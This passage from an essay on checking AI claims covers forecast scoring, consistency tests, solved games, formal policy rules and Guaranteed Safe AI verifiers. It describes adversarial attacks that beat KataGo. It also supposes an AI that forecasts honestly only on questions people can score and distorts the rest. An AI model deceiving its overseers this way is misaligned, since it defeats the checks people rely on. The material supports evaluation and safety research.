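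The laboratory work is stronger evidence that the array does something. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* reports that Anthropic's scientists synthesized the system and found that the array produces distinct short RNAs. But the article's headline overstates the evidence, because Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" and said only that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the preprint when the company announced the finding.

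A few days later, a University of Copenhagen biologist questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* names him as Mestre and adds that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings. Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on users' inputs and that its biology team had no access to them.

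If Mestre's team did find the same system, ART is more likely to be real, but Claude was not the first to find it. This would not show whether Claude used the team's work. Outsiders with a complete copy of the training data could run a program to search it for the team's text. Finding the text would show that Claude could have learned from it, but not that it did. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because the same idea might appear in other words.

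## Forecasts

Scientists can test a theory many times, but they can check a forecast of a single event against only one outcome. Suppose an AI system forecasts on Monday a 70 percent chance of rain on Tuesday. Like the prediction about the ward's sick leave, this forecast can't have a certificate. A program could recompute the 70 percent from the system's data and model, but that would only confirm the arithmetic.

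Waiting to see whether it rains on Tuesday doesn't show whether the forecast was right either. Rain is compatible with forecasts of both 30 and 90 percent, though it favours 90 percent because it is three times as likely if that forecast is right. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

It isn't obvious what the correct probability of rain would be. Someone with only a calendar might give the share of days when it rains at that time of year, while someone with a satellite picture might say 95 percent, and both could be making the best use of what they know.

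### Scoring a record

Once many questions have resolved, a program can score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

A forecaster who wants a low score should report what they believe. This table shows the options for someone who believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent:

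| Reported chance | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Some other scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the score were the plain distance between p and o, someone who believes 70 percent would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70 percent and 0.30 from reporting 100 percent.

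A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance happen. Calibration alone doesn't show much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster can be calibrated by saying 30 percent every day, for an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another forecaster might say 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest. If those forecasts are also calibrated, their average score is 0.09, and they are far more useful. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who makes suitable random choices can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about what causes them.

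A list of forecasts and outcomes can serve as a certificate for the claim that 500 past forecasts have an average score of 0.18. The trusted base then includes whoever recorded the outcomes. Users also need to know that the forecaster made the forecasts beforehand and left none out. Publishing a hash in advance can show that nobody changed the forecasts later, but not that the forecaster revealed all of them. Someone could publish hashes of 1,024 lists, covering every combination of ten yes-or-no answers, and afterwards reveal only the list that came true.

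### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80 percent chance. It takes about 150 resolved questions to tell whether such events really happen 80 percent of the time or only 70 percent. If the forecaster is calibrated, 120 of the 150 events will happen on average, and a test that fails any count outside the range from 111 to 129 will wrongly fail about one such forecaster in twenty. If the true rate is 70 percent, the average is 105, and the test will catch the overconfidence slightly more than 80 percent of the time. With 50 questions, the same kind of test would catch it less than half the time.

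All 150 forecasts have to be at 80 percent, so testing a forecaster at every probability level takes many more. The events also have to be independent, because one polling error may make fifty forecasts about seats in the same election all fail.

Forecasts of rare events are much harder to check. Suppose a system puts the yearly chance of some catastrophe at 0.1 percent when the right figure is 1 percent. The chance of a century without the catastrophe is about 90 percent under the first figure and 37 percent under the second, so such a century favours the wrong figure by about 2.5 to 1. Even if the system were right, it would take 299 years without the catastrophe to reject 1 percent at the usual 5 percent level. The mistake worsens the Brier score of the yearly forecasts by an average of only 0.000081. We could pool forecasts of many kinds of rare event, but we would have to assume that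 a system that is good at predicting dam failures is also good at predicting pandemics.

Scores for forecasts of distant events arrive too late to be useful. By the time a forecast for 2050 resolves, nobody will be using the system that made it.

### Faults that show before the outcome

Some faults in forecasts are visible before the outcome is known, because probabilities must obey certain rules. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 1, and the chance that A and B both happen can't exceed the chance of A.

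Suppose a system gives Tuesday a 60 percent chance of rain and a 60 percent chance of staying dry. If the system will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it doesn't, we can sell it both for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Together, the forecasts prove that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

Passing such checks is much weaker evidence, because a system that is certain of one detailed but false story about the future can be perfectly coherent.

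Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. They counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
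| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because it was measured by the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 counted as strong, whereas the first rule required a gap of 0.2. But GPT-4's small improvement over the older model on Bayes' rule still suggests that complicated rules stay useful for longer. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

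The same paper shows that strong systems can still have faults of this kind. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person, sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image. Such failures were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A superhuman forecaster might pass thousands of random checks and still have serious undetected inconsistencies.

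In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether coherence predicts accuracy. They applied ten consistency rules to a range of models and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. A set of answers failed if it was at least as incoherent as giving an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite a 60 percent chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites 58 percent of the time on questions from forecasting websites and 52 percent on questions generated from news articles.

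They then compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. One rule requires the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, to equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate. The team tested only a few models, and acknowledged that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

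When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to obey some coherence rules, the answers became more coherent on those rules but not on others, and the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Coherence scores would therefore be a poor target for training. They are still useful for comparing systems on questions about the distant future, and the team published 3,000 coherence checks on questions about events up to 2028.

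Forecasting systems have since improved, but they still make such mistakes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that AI agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100 percent but still sometimes misapply probability.

### Guarantees that assume a stable world

Some methods come with a theorem about future outcomes. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, uses any system's past errors to build an interval with a guaranteed chance of containing the next outcome.

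Suppose a system has forecast the noon temperature on 19 days, and we know how far off it was each time. If these 19 errors and tomorrow's are exchangeable, meaning equally likely to come in any order, then tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 20. It has an 18/20, or 90 percent, chance of being among the smallest 18, in which case it is no larger than the eighteenth smallest past error. If that past error was 2.5 degrees and tomorrow's forecast is 14 degrees, we can report an interval from 11.5 to 16.5 degrees with 90 percent coverage.

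Lean could check this argument, which works however bad the system is, because a bad system gets wider intervals. But the 90 percent is an average over all days. If a tenth of days are stormy, the intervals could contain the temperature on 95 percent of calm days and only 45 percent of stormy ones.

Exchangeability is also an empirical assumption, and it fails when conditions change. A system's errors over 19 quiet weeks in the oil market are a poor guide to its error in the week a war starts. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version of conformal prediction that widens its intervals after misses and narrows them after hits. It reaches the target coverage in the long run however the data change, but it may do so by mixing intervals that contain every possible value with intervals that contain none, so it is little help with a single important forecast.

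Outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives a different kind of guarantee. It compares a record of forecasts and real outcomes with a copy that replaces each outcome with the toss of a coin whose chance of heads equals the forecast. The forecasts are outcome-indistinguishable for a given set of tests if none of those tests can distinguish the real outcomes from the tossed ones with more than a small advantage.

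Suppose a system gives every winter day a 30 percent chance of rain. The wind is from the west on 40 percent of days, and it rains on 60 percent of those days and 10 percent of the others, so the overall rate is 30 percent. A test that covers all days won't find a difference between the forecast and the actual rate, but a test that covers only days with a west wind will. A learning algorithm can provably satisfy a chosen set of tests if it has enough past cases and new cases come from the same distribution. The definition doesn't require 30 percent to be the true probability of rain on any particular day, so it avoids the puzzle about single events. But someone has to choose the tests, and a change in the climate can invalidate the guarantee.

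Forecasts can change what happens. If people trust a system that predicts a bank will collapse, they may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks, which put each question to the model separately, aren't designed for such cases.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing power and data.

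The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so Metaculus also compares a team of the best AI systems with ten of its professional forecasters. The AI team trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In early 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points for that summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Together, the gap and p-value imply that the true gap could be about six points in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system.

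ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In November 2025 the developers of one system claimed in *AIA Forecaster* that its results on the benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. In July 2026 the institute concluded the same about several systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It warns that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

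Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, has an interest in disputing the result, but some of its criticisms are reasonable. *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the betting-market prices that ForecastBench shows them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) looked at all 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, and found none that demonstrably beat the price. The market questions are therefore weak evidence of independent skill for both AI systems and superforecasters.

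The best AI systems are probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence is too limited to rank them more precisely.

### Questions unlike those already scored

A good forecasting record justifies trust in a new forecast to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones. This is the exchangeability assumption again, which is hardest to defend for the questions people most want answered.

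Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses several kinds of forecasting question. A conditional question asks how likely a recession is if a certain party wins the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A causal question asks whether the party's victory would cause the recession. It never fully resolves, since nobody sees what would have happened if the party had lost. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. These tests can show whether a system understands causes in Freeciv, but people using the system would still have to assume that the skill carries over to economies.

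AI progress is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems that year. The Riemann proof appeared in November. This doesn't refute the forecast, because about one in twenty events given a 5 percent chance should happen. But forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to explain by luck. That still doesn't prove their method was faulty, because the misses may share a cause, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

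One professional told Hindustan Times that he thought people still had an edge in forecasting several years ahead, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Developers can score a system quickly by giving it only old data and asking about events that have since happened, but the scores are worthless if later information has leaked into the system's training.

A capable system might also recognize which questions people can score. It could then forecast honestly on those and distort its answers to the rest, and its record would look the same as an honest system's. Asking for predictions that resolve sooner helps a little. A system that predicts a disaster in 2050 should be able to name some signs that will appear by 2028, and people can check whether those appear. They would still have to judge whether the signs have much to do with the disaster.

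## Strategy and policy

Unlike a forecaster, a strategist has to choose what to do, often against opponents who will respond. The claim that an AI system's strategy can't lose covers everything an opponent might do. In some games this claim can have a certificate, because the rules define every possible move and what counts as winning.

### Games that computers have solved

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. We can work backwards from the end. A player who faces one or two stones takes them all and wins. A player who faces three has to leave one or two, and loses. With four or five stones, a player can leave three and win, so six is a losing number too, and so on. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of three. A checker only has to confirm that a player can reach a multiple of three from any other number, and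 that no move leads from one multiple of three to another.

Nobody knows such a shortcut for checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They first worked backwards to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forwards from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions or another known result. To prove that Black can draw, the search needs only one good move at each of Black's turns, though it has to cover every reply by White. It therefore examined only roughly 10^14 positions.

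Game researchers call a game weakly solved if they have a strategy that never loses from the starting position, though that strategy may not show how to beat an opponent who blunders. In a strongly solved game, they know the best result for every position.

The certificate is also incomplete. The full proof would have filled many tens of terabytes, so the team stored only the top ten million positions. A program recomputes the rest on request, taking about two minutes per search. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, had some of the computations verified independently, and argued that a stray error would almost certainly not change the outcome. This is good evidence, but readers must take more on trust than they would with a complete proof that a small program could check.

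In chess, computers have strongly solved the endings with few pieces. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, the seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion legal positions and take up 18.4 terabytes. Eight pieces allow nearly a hundred times as many positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes a 63-tebibyte table that covers the 1.3 percent in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These positions make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach, but full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

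A specification of perfect chess play has to include the drawing rules. In one seven-piece position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture. But a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so in a tournament this win would normally be a draw. Some endgame tables take the fifty-move rule into account and others don't, so users need to know which kind they are using.

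Makers of endgame tables have mostly tested them against other tables. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd instead wrote the laws of chess in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved that his tables for all four-piece endings without pawns follow from them. A theorem about one position might state that White can force checkmate within 15 moves but not within 14.

A proof can also certify a strategy that a person can remember. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) studies a set of rules for winning with a king and rook against a lone king by gradually shrinking the rectangle that confines it. The rules apply to 175,168 positions, and a machine-checked proof makes it unnecessary to look each one up.

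### A bound on what an opponent can win

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and a player who bluffs predictably will lose. A good strategy therefore has to make some choices at random, and it will sometimes lose a hand. Its certificate has to prove a limit on how much an opponent can win on average.

Suppose a program plays rock 40 percent of the time in rock, paper, scissors, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent who knows this should always play paper, which wins 40 percent of the games and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.1 points a game. This is the program's exploitability, which measures how far it falls short of the game's fair result against the strongest possible opponent. A checker only has to try the three fixed replies, because no mixture of them can do better than the best one. If the program played each option a third of the time, its exploitability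 would be zero.

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) did the same for a form of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. The program played against itself and shifted towards the choices that would have done better. This took 68.5 days on a cluster with 4,800 processor cores. The researchers then calculated that a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per game against the final strategy.

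To show how small this is, they imagined someone playing the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 games an hour, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. Luck moves the result of a single game by about 5 big blinds, and the average over all those games by about 0.0006 big blinds per game. This player would therefore have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after 70 years.

The calculation also proves that the dealer has an advantage of between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game. Each player's strategy proves a limit on what the other can achieve, as the multipliers do in a linear problem. The result depends on the software that computed the perfect opponent's winnings. Bowling and colleagues tested this software on small games and against independent calculations.

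*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes the exact exploitability of game-playing algorithms that language models discover. It does so because an algorithm that does well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their flaws can still lose badly to a new one.

### Superhuman play without a proof

Full chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and Go has about 10^172. Parts of a game can still have certificates. If a chess program reports a forced checkmate in five moves, a checker can verify this by going through every reply. But nobody can compute the exploitability of a whole chess or Go program, so people judge these programs by their results.

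Win rates can be very misleading. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. When the team changed KataGo so that it couldn't pass early, the same adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

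Training against the patched version produced a different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although the adversary loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

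KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attack almost stopped working, but a retrained version succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. They alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and separately replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table combines results from both papers with one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. The third column shows roughly how many positions the defending program examined before each move. Tseng's team put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions per move for the December 2023 version.

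| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | Ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
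| Practice positions, December 2023 | New attack in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

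The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the ninth row won only 4 percent of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little compute, and thought that training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. These tests ended in 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be more robust. But, as with a new cipher, failed attacks would not prove that a program is safe, however many there were.

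In other games too, an agent that beats ordinary opponents may not withstand one trained to exploit it. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a Pokémon-playing agent won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but opponents trained specifically to beat the study's strongest agents won about 100 percent of the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports on card-game agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them.

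### What is missing outside games

KataGo failed in a game whose rules it knew exactly, but nobody can list every possible move in a real negotiation in advance. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system how to negotiate pay with its nurses' union, and the system recommends an opening offer of 3 percent. The union could accept, refuse or strike, but it could also publish the hospital's accounts, ask nurses to turn down overtime or help them find jobs elsewhere. The hospital's own options may change too, for example if a court stops it from hiring temporary staff. Even small changes of this kind can ruin a trained strategy. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), agents that had learned poker and other games by playing against themselves did badly when an adversary removed important moves, and further training did not help them recover.

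Poker players know that their opponents want chips, but the hospital may not know whether the union cares more about pay or night shifts, and the union has reasons not to reveal it. Exploitability also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas the hospital and the union could both gain from a deal with fewer night shifts, and a long strike could hurt both. A strategy designed to withstand the worst possible opponent might prevent such a deal.

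The hospital would also have to decide what counts as success. Its finance director may want to save money, its head nurse may want experienced staff to stay, and its patients may care most about waiting times. Which of these aims should take priority is an evaluative question, like whether a rota is fair.

Finally, the negotiation happens only once. If the offer leads to a strike, the hospital can't go back and offer 5 percent instead, and one strike doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

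### Can a model of the situation help?

One reply is that a game-theoretic model can supply everything that is missing, because it lists the possible moves and assigns a value to each outcome. Bowling and colleagues point out that the kind of model they used for poker also applies to auctions, negotiations and security.

Suppose a 3 percent rise would cost the hospital 3 million dollars and a 5 percent rise 5 million. The union will certainly accept 5 percent. If the hospital offers 3 percent, the union will strike with probability q. A strike would cost the hospital 4 million dollars and end in a 5 percent rise, for a total of 9 million. The average cost of offering 3 percent is therefore 3(1 − q) + 9q, or 3 + 6q, million dollars, which is less than 5 million only if q is below one-third.

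Lean can check this reasoning, which shows the hospital what the advice depends on. But as with the axiom about sick leave, the model has moved the hard questions into the trusted base, so the hospital still has to judge how likely a strike is, whether only its own money counts, and whether it is safe to leave out the overtime ban.

A simulation would let the system try its advice a million times instead of once, but only against a simulated union. KataGo also had millions of practice games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that its weakness came from playing only against itself, since an opponent that reasons the same way may never expose a blind spot. An AI system that builds its own simulated union could have the same problem, and it could also simulate the rules incorrectly.

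Proofs about strategy work better when someone can set and enforce the rules. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is never worse than any other bid. If the item is worth $100 to you and the highest rival bid is $80, any bid above $80 wins it for $80, so bidding less than $100 gains you nothing. If the highest rival bid is $120, you could win only by paying more than the item is worth to you. The proof holds whatever the other bidders want, but it doesn't cover bribes or secret agreements between bidders, which the auctioneer has to prevent by other means.

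### The parts of a congestion charge

A policy recommendation often combines several kinds of claim. Suppose an AI system advises a city to charge $10 a day for driving into the centre. It predicts that the charge will cut the number of cars entering on a weekday from 100,000 to 80,000, raise $200 million a year, and leave the city better off.

A program can confirm the revenue figure because it is arithmetic. If 80,000 cars each pay $10 on 250 weekdays, the charge raises $200 million. The program can also calculate that the charge would raise only $175 million with 70,000 cars.

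The prediction that a congestion charge will reduce traffic is an empirical claim about drivers. It is plausible, because traffic into central Stockholm fell by about a fifth during a trial of such a charge in 2006, but another city may have worse buses or richer drivers. After the charge starts, the city can count the cars, though nobody can observe how many would have come without it.

Whether the city will be better off depends partly on who gains and who loses. Suppose everyone accepts a forecast that bus passengers will gain $70 million a year from faster journeys, and that low-paid workers who have to drive will lose $40 million. Adding these gives a net gain of $30 million. But a dollar usually matters more to someone with less money. If the city counts each dollar the low-paid workers lose as two, their loss becomes $80 million, the net result is a loss of $10 million, and the recommendation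 reverses.

Lean can prove that the charge is a net benefit for every weight below 1.75 and a net loss for every weight above it, but it can't deduce the right weight. Facts about traffic and incomes don't determine how much one person's loss should count against another person's gain, so any proof that the city should introduce the charge needs a premise that sets the weight. Counting every dollar equally is also such a premise. Even the $70 million depends on a choice, because someone had to put a price on an hour of a passenger's time. If the price is what each passenger would pay to save the hour, rich passengers' time counts for more.

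If every group gained, any positive weights would give the same verdict. A checker could also reject a version of the charge if another version left every group better off. Both conclusions would still depend on the forecasts, and most disputed policies leave some groups worse off.

### Laws and permissions as code

Once a city has settled on a charge, the rules for collecting it are much easier to formalize. Many tax and benefit laws also amount to a calculation. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language for translating such laws into code. Its designers used it to write the whole calculation of French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They also found a discrepancy between their program and OpenFisca, another program that calculates French benefits. If the law allows only one correct answer, a discrepancy proves that at least one program is wrong,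 but someone has to read the law to find out which.

Automatic solvers can analyse some of this code. They could help legislators find unintended effects. *DueList* (2026) tests a new solver on problems that include French inheritance rules and the income brackets for housing benefits. Suppose a law pays a family $150 a month if its income is at most $70,000 a year, and $75 a month otherwise. A family at the limit that earns one more dollar loses $900 a year in benefits. A program that pays exactly these amounts is provably correct. A solver could find the sudden drop, but legislators have to decide whether they want it.

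Access rules, which determine who may see or change what in a computer system, are even better suited to proof. *Cedar* (Cutler et al., 2024) describes a language for writing them, developed by Amazon Web Services. Its rules translate exactly into logic, so a tool can prove that a rewritten set of rules grants the same permissions as the old one. As with two versions of a circuit, the tool looks for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If a hospital's old rules let every nurse read every patient's file, the new rules will pass the check only if they do too.

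Cedar's developers also modelled the language in Lean and proved some of its properties. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found four bugs while writing the proofs, all in the part that checks rules for mistakes. Randomized testing, which included comparing the Lean model with the production code, helped them find 21 more in various parts of the system.

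Amazon also sells a compliance check for text written by AI systems. Its Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, turn a document such as a company's leave policy into logical rules and test whether a chatbot's answers follow from them. Amazon advertised accuracy of up to 99 percent, which does not show how accurate the checks typically are. As with program specifications, mistakes are most likely in the translation into logic. Some rules, such as one allowing leave for "serious family reasons", cannot be fully translated because a solver cannot determine which reasons qualify.

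Even a perfect compliance check doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. A program could prove that a city had billed every recorded car correctly under its congestion charge, but it could do the same if the charge were $1,000 a day or applied only to drivers whose surnames begin with M.

A more capable AI system may also be better at complying with rules in ways that the people who wrote them would object to. If a company asks a system to reduce its tax bill, the system might find an arrangement that no legislator had thought of and prove that the arrangement breaks no rule. Even though the proof would be valid, the arrangement could defeat the purpose of the tax.

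## Attempts to extend formal guarantees to physical and social systems

A proof about a hospital's pay offer is only as good as the model of the union behind it. Some AI researchers see this as a reason to build much better models of machines, power grids and even people, so that a proof could cover what an AI system's outputs do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a framework for this with three parts:

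- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

### A dam with a verifier

Suppose an AI system controls a dam. The reservoir can hold 100 units of water and now contains 60. According to the world model, the river adds between 0 and 30 units a day. The safety specification requires that the reservoir never hold more than 100 units and that the dam never release more than 40 in a day, because a larger release would flood a town downstream.

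The AI system proposes releasing 10 units a day for three days. The verifier uses the world model to calculate the highest level the water could reach, which is 80 after one day, 100 after two and 120 after three, and rejects the plan. The system then proposes releasing 20 units a day. The highest possible levels are now 70, 80 and 90, so the verifier accepts the plan, and these figures serve as the certificate. The dam acts only on plans the verifier has accepted.

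The world model only has to be a sound overapproximation, which means that it allows everything the river can do, and possibly more. It doesn't forecast the weather. It would still be sound if it allowed 35 units a day, but the verifier would reject the second plan too, because the water could reach 105.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
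| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law; 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: a panel of human judges; 2: ordinary language that an AI system interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties; 4: logic that relies on neural networks to recognize human concepts; 5: rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | 6: hand-written rules for broad safety properties; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
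| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: increasingly systematic tests; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: methods that would cover every input if they ran forever; 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains after a finite time | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for a person to check |

The proof that 2^67 − 1 is composite is at level 5 for the world model, because the number is composite whatever the world is like. The dam's model might reach level 3 if hydrologists audited it. A level 7 specification would have to settle every question of value in advance, including how to weigh bus passengers against drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but they allow one system to combine a strong model of its sensors with a weaker model of the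 people it deals with.

### A guarantee relative to a model

Like the ward's proof about sick leave, the dam's certificate depends on an assumption. It assumes that the river never adds more than 30 units in a day, so the reservoir may overflow if a storm brings 80. Every guarantee that uses a world model depends on the model's assumptions in this way, and even a level 4 model would depend on physical laws that only experiments can support.

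Dalrymple and colleagues propose including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan the verifier has accepted for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the river exceeds 30 units on at most one day in a thousand. An accepted plan for 100 days is then at least 90 percent likely to be safe, but for 1,000 days the guarantee drops to 37 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is itself an empirical claim and may rest on flood records from a different climate.

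Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes some precautions in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One is a simple backup controller. A backup that can release 30 units a day from the dam can stop the water from rising, whatever its level, so the verifier only has to check a step or two ahead that the AI system leaves the backup able to take over. Another is a monitor that compares the real river with the model and switches to the backup when they differ. The monitor helps only if there is still time to act. If the reservoir holds 90 units and the storm adds 80 overnight, switching over in the morning is too late.

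### A DNA synthesizer with a proof

A year before the framework appeared, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that building AI systems that provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities. They also said that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, and can demand a safety proof for an action even from an AI system they don't understand.

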